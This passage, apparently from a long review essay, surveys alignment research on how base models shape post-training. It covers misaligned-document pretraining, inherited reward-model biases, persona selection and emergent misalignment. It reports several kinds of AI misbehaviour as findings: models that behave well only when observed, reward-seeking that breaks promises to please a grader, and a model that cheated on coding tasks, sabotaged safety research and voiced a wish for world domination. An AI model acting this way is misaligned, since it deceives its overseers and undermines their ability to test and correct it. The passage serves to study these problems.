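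### Less misaligned after misaligned documents

The strangest result came from the model with misaligned documents throughout pretraining. It started out slightly worse than the unfiltered model (51% against 45%) but ended up clearly better (21% against 34%).

If post-training supplied the same evidence to every model, it would add the same amount to each model's log-odds, and the order of the models couldn't change. With the plainer prompt, the log-odds of a misaligned choice fell by 1.04 for this model and by 0.15 for the unfiltered one, and rose by 0.33 for the model with aligned documents.

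On the held-out questions, the misaligned-document model and the unfiltered model both chose the misaligned action 40% of the time before post-training. After identical post-training, the rate was 19% for the misaligned-document model and 39% for the unfiltered model. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the earlier scores. This seems to be a real example of two priors that match on the available summaries but lead to different posteriors.

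Supervised fine-tuning can explain part of the pattern. It trains different models to imitate the same examples, so extreme rates should move towards the middle. The late-insertion models fit this explanation, since their rates fell from 67% and 74% with misaligned documents and rose from 6% and 1% with aligned ones. But this convergence can only narrow the gap between models, so it can't explain one model overtaking another.

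Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily if the model saw a lot of it early in training. They cite Li and colleagues, who argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that some undesirable pretraining data can be useful for this reason. The misaligned documents also explain why the AI rejected the aligned alternative, so they may have taught the model what an aligned choice looks like. On this account, the same post-training examples shift a model further if it already distinguishes the behaviours they're about.

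A less interesting possibility is that the averages are misleading. If one model gives the misaligned action a 51% chance on every question, a shift of −1.04 in log-odds lowers its average to 27%. If another model is practically certain of the misaligned action on 45% of the questions and of the aligned action on the rest, the same shift barely changes its average. The models' ranking would reverse even though post-training shifted the log-odds by the same amount on every question.

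The result could also be due to chance. Testing eight versions of a prompt measures how much the wording matters, not how much a second training run would differ. This model had already behaved oddly before post-training. Its rate of misaligned choices dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in the set-up that would explain the drop. It would be rash to conclude that misaligned documents make models safer, because the models that got them late finished worse than the unfiltered model.

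Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, also found evidence that the same training data can have different effects on different models. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on sets of 100 passages about animal welfare and measured how strongly each model favoured answers sympathetic to animals. Nine of the ten style features they compared moved the score in the same direction on both models, but often by different amounts. Confident wording, compared with tentative wording, raised the score by 0.19 on Llama and by 0.01 on Mistral. Vivid descriptions of harm raised it by about 0.1 on both. The scores are differences in log-probability per token, which is roughly the scale on which a simple Bayesian account would predict equal shifts.

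### Replications on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

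On the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and all three chose the aligned action more often than the original models had. The pattern disappeared on tests less similar to those questions. The aligned-document and misaligned-document models scored about the same on most tests of chat behaviour, which included deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. In agentic tests, where the model could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

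Misaligned documents sometimes helped here too. Both models with extra documents did at least as well as the one without on every chat test, and the misaligned documents worked better than the aligned ones on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. OpenAI's researchers guess that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient, so the model learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues explained their own anomaly in a similar way. OpenAI's researchers note that the documents might instead have made the models better at recognising a test.

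In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a different design on open models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew, then taught all the models the task through further fine-tuning.

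After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, the largest model followed the charter in 90% of its choices when all 8,192 fine-tuning examples were compatible with both motives. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of those examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%, so a small amount of direct evidence outweighed a much larger amount of background text. In the reverse experiment, cost-minimising choices fell less, from 92% to 46%.

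The documents had more influence on behaviour that the fine-tuning examples did not cover. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five whether or not they had been trained on documents about the charter. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. This fits the theory of supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model matters most where there are no examples.

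The documents had less influence when fine-tuning used reinforcement learning. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points under supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 under reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single run per setting.

Baines and colleagues also describe more favourable evidence from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow improved behaviour on agentic tests unlike the training data, and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. These documents differed in kind from the fictional scenarios that OpenAI tested, which may explain the different results.

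### Reward models with inherited values

In the experiments so far, the reward or the examples were the same for every model. But reward models usually start out as language models too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the choice of language model affects the scores a reward model gives.

Ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A dictionary that psychologists use identifies words of *agency*, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern individual goals, and words of *communion*, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question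 was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words.

The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves, a random score from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference was clearer among the top-ranked words, which matter most for training. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

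Several developers had trained these reward models on different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They also tried between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, and needed roughly 100,000 to bring the two models close together.

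That number doesn't apply to every pair of models. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and after 100,000 comparisons it still differed clearly from both of the others. A Llama–Gemma pair from another group kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Its developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too. Most comparisons probably have little to do with whether freedom is better than love, which would explain why it takes so many to close the gap.

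Christian and colleagues started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions, so some of the inherited difference could come from post-training. Not all of it can, because the pretrained versions show the same pattern in the probabilities they assign to these words. However, these results are for single words, while reward models normally score paragraphs.

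Language models themselves may behave similarly. In *Inside You Are Many Wolves*, Murthy and colleagues (2026) used cognitive models of how a speaker balances competing aims to track value trade-offs during preference training. According to Christian and colleagues, Murthy's team found that the choice of base model had a lasting effect, with the largest gaps at the start of training and a smaller gap remaining at the end.

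### The base model enters twice

An inherited bias in the reward gives the base model a second way into the tilted distribution. For any two responses to a prompt, the formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The base model affects the first term on the right through the reference model. If the reward model comes from the same base, the base model also affects the second term, where its effect is divided by β.

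Suppose people have no preference between the answers "Freedom" and "Love". Reference model A gives "Freedom" 73% of the time and reference model B gives it 27% of the time, so their log-odds are 1 and −1. Each developer builds a reward model from the same base as its reference model, and each reward model scores the word its base gives more often 0.05 points too high. In the Bradley–Terry model, this small error means predicting that raters choose the word 51.2% of the time instead of 50%.

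| β | Log-odds added by the biased reward | "Freedom" after fine-tuning, model A | "Freedom" after fine-tuning, model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±0.05 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.1 | ±0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | ±1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.02 | ±2.5 | 97% | 3% |

With an accurate reward, the rates would stay at 73% and 27% for every β. Developers lower β to give the reward more weight relative to the base model, but here lowering it makes the two models more different, because the reward contains the base model's bias. Adjusting the KL penalty doesn't remove that bias from the reward, so, as Christian and colleagues point out, it deals with only half of the problem.

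More human comparisons can reduce the error in the reward, but they don't change the reference model's own preferences. Building the reward model from another model family brings in that family's bias, which may partly cancel the reference model's bias or add to it. The table is calculated from the formula, because Christian and colleagues measured the reward models' scores but didn't train language models with them.

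This also complicates keeping post-training the same. Two developers who use the same human comparisons but build their own reward models will get different rewards. If they share one finished reward model, they will get the same reward, but their test will miss the second route. A program that checks mathematical answers isn't built from a base model, so with one, only the route through the reference model remains.

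### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and trained models on mathematics with rewards that were random or even favoured wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics benchmarks, but other families didn't show the same improvement, according to Clay and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math also wrote its reasoning as code more often after this training, which suggests that the training had brought out an existing tendency.

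A purely random reward has the same average for every response, so the tilted distribution equals the reference distribution. Any lasting improvement therefore has to come from the training process rather than the distribution it targets.

Clay and colleagues think the range of training prompts explains what happens. On a narrow set of mathematics problems, a model repeatedly samples its most likely answers, and random rewards reinforce them. If those answers are usually right, accuracy goes up. On a broad set of prompts, random rewards reinforce all kinds of behaviour and gradually erase what the model has learned.

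In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards between 0 and 1. With 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy rose on two mathematics benchmarks. With 10,000 prompts from ordinary chat conversations, its accuracy barely improved on one benchmark and fell on the other.

They also trained Olmo 3, whose scores don't improve under random rewards. When the version that had been through supervised fine-tuning was trained on 10,000 varied prompts, its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics prompts, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while the general-knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62% and instruction following from about 79% to 77%.

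The GSM8K result fits their explanation poorly. If random rewards reinforce a model's usual answers, a model that is right 86% of the time should have improved. It may have done much worse on the 100 training problems than on GSM8K, so that the rewards reinforced wrong answers. In that case, its benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of random rewards.

It's also unclear why chance rewards should favour common answers. A model samples its common answers more often, so they receive more lucky rewards, but also more unlucky ones. If the algorithm compares each reward with the average, as GRPO does, these cancel out over many samples. Something in the sampling noise or the algorithm must therefore turn random rewards into a consistent push. The narrow and broad sets also differed in size and subject, so training on 100 prompts repeated many times may have different effects from training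 on 10,000 for reasons other than variety.

Whatever the mechanism, this result is a reason for caution about experiments on a single model family. If a new reward improves Qwen's performance in mathematics, a random reward might have done the same. Using a random reward as a control and repeating the test on another model family would show how much of the gain comes from the new reward.

### From small open models to frontier systems

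Only the experiments that add or remove documents can link a difference in behaviour to particular training text. Comparisons between Llama, Gemma and Qwen help a developer choosing between them, but can't show which of the many differences between the families is responsible. The random-reward comparison is even less controlled, because Qwen2.5-Math was a base model specialised in mathematics and the Olmo model in the narrow test had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

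The base model's influence doesn't seem to disappear as models get larger. When Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Freedom" and "Love" in Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion, the gap between the families generally grew with size. Baines and colleagues found that their documents affected larger models but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried. Neither study tested today's largest models, and both concern what a model inherits before its developer's full post-training.

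The amount and kind of post-training may matter more than size. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, less than 1% of the pretraining total, and no reinforcement learning. Frontier developers do much more of both. OpenAI's replication included reinforcement learning but not safety training, which could have strengthened the documents' effect or hidden it.

Multiple-choice questions are particularly weak evidence because they show which of two written actions a model selects, not what it would do over a long task with real tools. OpenAI's three models differed on these questions but behaved alike in agentic tests. Conversation can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding differences in behaviour. In the dispatch experiment, the model that followed the charter only 13% of the time after 164 conflicting examples still described and endorsed it about as readily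 as the model that followed it 90% of the time.

Repeated runs would settle whether the reversal after misaligned documents is real. At $35,000 per model, training each of the four original versions five times would cost about $700,000, which is a lot for an academic group but very little for a frontier developer. The results would still not establish whether a much larger model would show the same effect after months of reinforcement learning.

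## Behaviour that the training data leave undecided

More post-training can overcome many differences between base models, but not a difference that would show only in situations missing from the training data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, both behaviours earned the same reward, so more training on such levels favoured neither.

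The training data can also leave undecided which persona, or character that the base model can imitate, a language model adopts. Two personas may behave identically on every training prompt but differently elsewhere. In that case, the relevant prior is over personas rather than responses.

### Two personas that predict the same data

Suppose a base model behaves as a mixture of personas. Persona $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $P_k(y \mid x)$. If training followed Bayes' rule exactly, it would multiply each persona's weight by the probability that the persona gives to the training responses, then rescale the weights to sum to one. The ratio between any two weights would become

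$$\frac{w_a'}{w_b'} = \frac{w_a}{w_b}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_a(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_b(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

If two personas give each training response the same probability, every likelihood ratio in the product is 1, so the relative probability of the two personas stays the same however many examples there are.

Suppose a base model assigns 1% probability to an aligned assistant and 0.1% to a "conditional" assistant, which behaves well only when someone is observing it. Other personas share the remaining 98.9%. The training examples all show good behaviour under observation, so the two assistants predict them equally well. The other personas give each example half the probability that the two assistants do.

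| Training examples | Aligned assistant | Conditional assistant | Other personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 24% | 2.4% | 74% |
| 10 | 84% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 91% | 9.1% | 0.01% |

Suppose the base model gives one persona ten times the weight of another, and the two respond identically to the training prompts. Training removes the personas that respond differently but leaves the ratio between these two at ten to one. Reinforcement learning towards the tilted distribution also preserves the ratio. It multiplies each persona's weight by the average of exp(r/β) over that persona's responses, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and this average is the same for both personas at every β.

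A test would never reveal the conditional assistant if the model could tell that someone was watching. In a situation that looked unobserved, the model would act as that assistant in about one conversation in eleven, compared with one in a thousand before training.

Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* if the data are equally probable under different values of it. Bayesians can still calculate a posterior for such a quantity, but the econometrician Dale Poirier pointed out in 1998 that in such cases there is always something the data are uninformative about, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Here, that is the ratio of the two assistants' probabilities. In 1997 the statisticians Andrew Neath and Francisco Samaniego studied a case in which the data determine only the sum of two probabilities, so the split between them depends on the prior. They found that even with unlimited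 data, the posterior estimate of one of the probabilities can be further from the truth than the prior estimate was.

This makes the problem different from prior–data conflict, which enough evidence can resolve.

### Evidence that could separate them

To tell the two assistants apart, a developer needs a situation in which they would act differently. Suppose the aligned assistant always behaves well, and the conditional one does so only half the time when it believes that nobody is watching. Each good response in such a situation doubles the odds in favour of the aligned assistant, so seven of them raise the odds from 10:1 to more than 1,000:1.

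A developer who grades a response has observed it. Training can include situations that look unobserved, but the same change in the odds takes about 920 examples if the conditional assistant recognises 99 out of every 100 as observed, and no number of examples is enough if it recognises them all.

Text about the assistant is another kind of evidence. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no demonstrations of this. Training on documents that describe an assistant as acting the same way whether or not anyone is watching could therefore make a model more likely to act that way, even if no graded response could. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues added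 to pretraining may work partly in this way.

A model's internal activity might also help distinguish between explanations that fit the same outputs. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither persona lies. The answers would be the same, but the computation behind them would differ. A detector based on how the model represents lying characters might catch Alice's lie but miss the switch to Bob.

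### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed in February 2026 that real assistants work largely as a mixture of personas, developing an idea that several earlier writers had discussed. In their formal statement, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training updates this distribution, using each training episode as evidence to give more weight to hypotheses that predict the Assistant's response and less to those that predict the opposite. The conversation can further narrow the resulting posterior over Assistant personas. On this view, one can predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

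They don't claim that this is a complete account of behaviour, or that the Assistant is a single consistent character. They also accept that post-training can teach new abilities. For instance, no persona from pretraining knows how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it.

Because persona weights apply to every prompt, this account explains why evidence from one kind of task can change behaviour on another. The formula for the tilted distribution does not explain this.

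The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. According to Marks and colleagues, the fine-tuning data favour characters who would insert a security flaw that nobody had asked for. Such a character might be malicious, subversive or merely sarcastic, and each of those traits also affects how it behaves in other conversations. Marks and colleagues similarly report that after Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

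Emergent misalignment is a case of undecided behaviour. Examples of insecure code can't show whether the Assistant is malicious everywhere or only when it writes code, because a character of either kind would write the same code. Suppose the base model gives four times as much weight to characters who are malicious only in code as to characters who are malicious everywhere. After exact Bayesian updating, the model would be malicious in 20% of conversations that don't involve code, however many examples of insecure code it was trained on.

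Changing the prompt in the training examples changes what they imply about the assistant. If the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the response is no longer evidence of a malicious character. Models trained on the same code with such prompts don't become broadly misaligned. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, also removed the desire for world domination from the version of Claude that had learned to cheat.

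This explanation may be too flexible. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have explained friendly behaviour if the fine-tuned models had shown it. Many of the flaws in the training data weaken this objection, because they were introduced for no apparent reason and look more like sabotage than carelessness. For some other results, the theory could less easily have explained the opposite outcome. A model trained to use archaic bird names, for example, answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. Still, these are explanations of known results, and predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

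### Traces in the base model

If post-training selects a persona, the base model should already contain something like it. Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues review, found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model behaves like an AI assistant. The Assistant persona lies at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity toward the other end, models behaved as if they were no longer AI assistants. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

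Similarly, OpenAI researchers identified a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening or weakening this feature changes how often the model misbehaves. In pretraining documents, the feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have used a character type that the model could already represent.

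Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the outputs of base and aligned models. When they gave base models a few example conversations and rough hints about what the answer should contain, the base models' answers were as similar to aligned models' answers as aligned models' answers were to each other. They also found that aligned models lose variety mainly by dropping irrelevant and unhelpful text and by combining information from several possible answers into one longer answer. They conclude that alignment techniques bring out the useful assistant-like part of a base model's behaviour without extending it.

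This is good evidence about ordinary answers, although the hints supplied some of the content. It is much weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because the aligned assistant and the conditional one would give the same ordinary answers. A base model that can reproduce those answers might therefore have either persona, or both.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 models on a set of test prompts, then fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data such as risky financial advice. The activity recorded before fine-tuning explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in how aligned the later answers were. So the starting model matters, but this doesn't show that personas are the reason. Some prompts may make a harmful answer easier to give, and the activity could reflect the subject of the prompt as much as any persona.

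### Gradient descent is not Bayes' rule

Marks and colleagues discuss a stricter view, that fine-tuning is conditioning, meaning that it only reweights the hypotheses in the model's existing distribution, as Bayes' rule would. They judge this too strong for the evidence. A simple calculation shows how far gradient descent can depart from Bayes' rule even when the personas never change.

Let each persona's weight depend on an adjustable score $\theta_k$, with $w_k$ proportional to $e^{\theta_k}$. A small gradient step that makes a training response $y$ more probable changes the scores by an amount proportional to

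$$\Delta\theta_k \propto w_k\left(\frac{P_k(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)} - 1\right),$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the whole mixture. For the aligned and conditional assistants the bracket is identical, but the aligned assistant has ten times the weight, so its score rises ten times as fast. The ratio that Bayes' rule would have kept fixed now grows. If we treat the other personas as one and follow the steps until they hold only 1% of the weight, the result is:

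| Learning rule | Aligned assistant | Conditional assistant | Other personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Small gradient steps on the scores | 98.9% | 0.12% | 1% |

The improvement depends entirely on the aligned assistant starting with more weight. If the starting weights had been swapped, the conditional assistant would have ended with 98.9%. The data still don't distinguish between the two, and the starting weights matter more than they would under Bayes' rule. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics as one way a starting point can shape reinforcement learning. A real network has no separate score for each persona, so the figures show only that the learning rule can greatly change the outcome.

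Chance can also change a ratio that the reward does not affect. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen chat model to answer questions, mostly about itself, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Zhong worded the reward question in two ways and ran each version with 30 random seeds. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced different personas: some claimed human-like feelings, one group sounded like party loyalists, and others wrote incoherent text. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project, and a reward with no fixed criteria is an extreme case. Still, the experiment shows that a starting model and a set of prompts needn't determine the resulting persona.

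### Traits that spread without a reward

The balance between two personas can also shift because one earns slightly more reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation from population genetics, which relates the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, reward corresponds to reproductive success.

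*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait had no effect on the reward but was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not change if no response to any training prompt displayed it. Misbehaviour that occurs only when nobody is watching is an example of such a trait, because graded responses never display it.

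A small correlation can reverse the odds. Suppose the conditional assistant pays more attention to how its work will be graded, so that each rewarded response is 0.5% more probable from it than from the aligned assistant. Under Bayes' rule, 1,000 such responses multiply the conditional assistant's odds by about 147, so odds of ten to one in favour of the aligned assistant become about fifteen to one against it. The training data now determine the ratio between the two, but the result is due to flaws in the grading.

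### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues study a real version of this problem. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its responses, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, because a model can do either without the other. A reward-seeking model might behave as intended, but for an unintended reason. For example, it might notice that it could write code that merely passes the tests, but solve the task properly because it works out that a grader would probably catch the shortcut.

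Developers would normally deal with a wrong goal by adding training situations where that goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. This may not work if the wrong goal is reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well in the new situations too.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example. The researchers gave the two parties conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials that specified only one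 party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

They applied this to two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In the test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
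| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend, on average, across 14 coding evaluations that measured harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation mark. When the documents contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership and no grader was involved, the gap changed comparatively little during training. In a check on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please one party, the method also identified the correct party.

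These checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would get, so the experiment can't show how much reward-seeking would remain after that training. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Differences in model size or in the amount of reinforcement learning might explain the different result.

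### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

A habit of thinking about the grader can help in many environments, whereas most shortcuts help in only one. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, which could help test such hypotheses.

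A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how variety could have this effect. Under GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a fraction $p$ of attempts and has an average advantage $\bar A$ gains log-weight in proportion to $p\bar A$ per batch. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut, which appears in 10% of attempts there, while reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1% of attempts in every environment, and both have the same average advantage. If training divides its attempts equally among $N$ environments, each shortcut appears in $10\%/N$ of all attempts. With more than 100 environments, reasoning about the grader therefore initially grows faster than any of the shortcuts.

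If reward-seeking reasoning starts out ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments to become dominant. On a logarithmic plot of starting probability against number of environments, the boundary where it becomes dominant is a straight line. The boundary is also nearly straight in the more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL*. A very low starting probability therefore gives only limited protection, because enough variety in the environments can still make reward-seeking dominant.

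However, a sincere intention to do what the developers want also works in every environment, so variety should help it too. Varied training can eliminate narrow tricks without favouring reward-seeking over good intentions. Which of those two it favours depends on how often the grader rewards something the developers didn't want, and how well the model can detect those cases.

### Could training create something new?

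Reward-seeking is compatible with the persona selection model. Someone who studies only what will be in the exam is a familiar human character, and reinforcement learning may select that character from the base model's repertoire. The opposing view is that long training can produce goals that no pretrained persona had. Marks and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, because randomly initialised networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on.

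They think personas already learned in pretraining have two advantages. First, current post-training may add relatively little to what the model learned in pretraining, although researchers dispute this for reasoning ability. Second, using these personas is an easy way to fit the training data. A base model can already simulate people pursuing many kinds of goals, and gradient descent probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms before building new ones, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

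Some observations don't fit a model that only predicts what a character would write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between an easy probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. Claude had to continue the user's turn rather than speak as the Assistant. It continued with "heads", which would select the harmless task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters, or post-training may have given the network preferences of its own, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

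Comparisons of internal features are also inconclusive. Most features keep their meaning through post-training, and in one study fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. But a few new features could have a large effect on behaviour, and those identified so far often concern refusals and questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues add that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make inheritance look more complete than it is.

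The researchers who explain a fine-tuned model's behaviour by personas learned in pretraining are unsure how complete their account is, and whether it will hold for future models. More post-training gives a network more opportunity to learn goals that don't belong to any persona, and makes it less like its base model overall. Training on tasks far from human experience, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data, might be hard to fit with any human-like character. But each new generation's pretraining data contain more text about earlier AI assistants, which gives later models a richer character to build on. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the researchers did not find that their account predicted behaviour any less well, though this is an informal impression from working closely with the models, not a measurement.

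Persona may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence a model's actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. Checking what a grader wants could be one such pattern, shared by many personas. Training could then spread the pattern without selecting an existing persona or creating a new one.

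### Telling selection from creation

The two accounts predict different results in several experiments:

| Experiment | Expected if training selects a persona | Expected if training creates a disposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt the base model to show the disposition | Suitable examples bring it out | No examples bring it out, although the model understands the task |
| Vary the share of a persona in the base model, then train identically | The original differences still affect the result | Long training gives similar results from every base |
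| Train one trait and test unrelated ones | Other traits of the same kind of character appear | Only traits that help to earn reward appear |
| Trace the internal activity that controls the disposition | It also controls characters in the base model | It is new, and the base model has no equivalent |

The second row needs careful interpretation, because training can also select the same persona from every base if that persona's reward advantage is large enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives evidence that both the starting frequency of a behaviour and the reward matter. Behaviour after supervised fine-tuning predicted behaviour after reinforcement learning, but some behaviours became greatly more or less frequent. Predictions improved when the developers combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. This is much like adding evidence to prior log-odds,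 and it leaves a role for the base model even when the reward decides the outcome.

For emergent misalignment, the third and fourth rows favour selection, since training on bird names also brought out nineteenth-century facts, and the feature that controls misbehaviour was already active on pretraining text. The evidence on reward-seeking is much weaker, because Højmark and colleagues compared an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning with a later one, not with the base model. A direct test would also apply their contrasting documents to the base model, prompt it to play a range of assistants, and check whether any of those assistants already follows the grader as closely as the later checkpoint does.

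## Return to base-model behaviour under later fine-tuning

Companies and researchers often fine-tune an assistant further after its developers have finished training it, for example on company documents or school mathematics. This can make the assistant help with harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. One explanation is that post-training only suppresses the base model's behaviour without removing it, and further training brings it back. If so, tests run straight after post-training underestimate how much the assistant's behaviour depends on its base model.

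### The elasticity theorem

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency *elasticity* and divide it into two parts. *Resistance* means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. *Rebound* means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it moves back when later examples favour the opposite behaviour.

Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. A standard coding method can use the model's next-token probabilities to store text, with shorter codes for more probable text, so training a model to predict a dataset also trains it to compress that dataset. When a model learns from several datasets, the theory assumes that the probability it gives each sequence is an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes.

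Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. As $D_3$ grows, the theorem relates the changes in compression of the first two:

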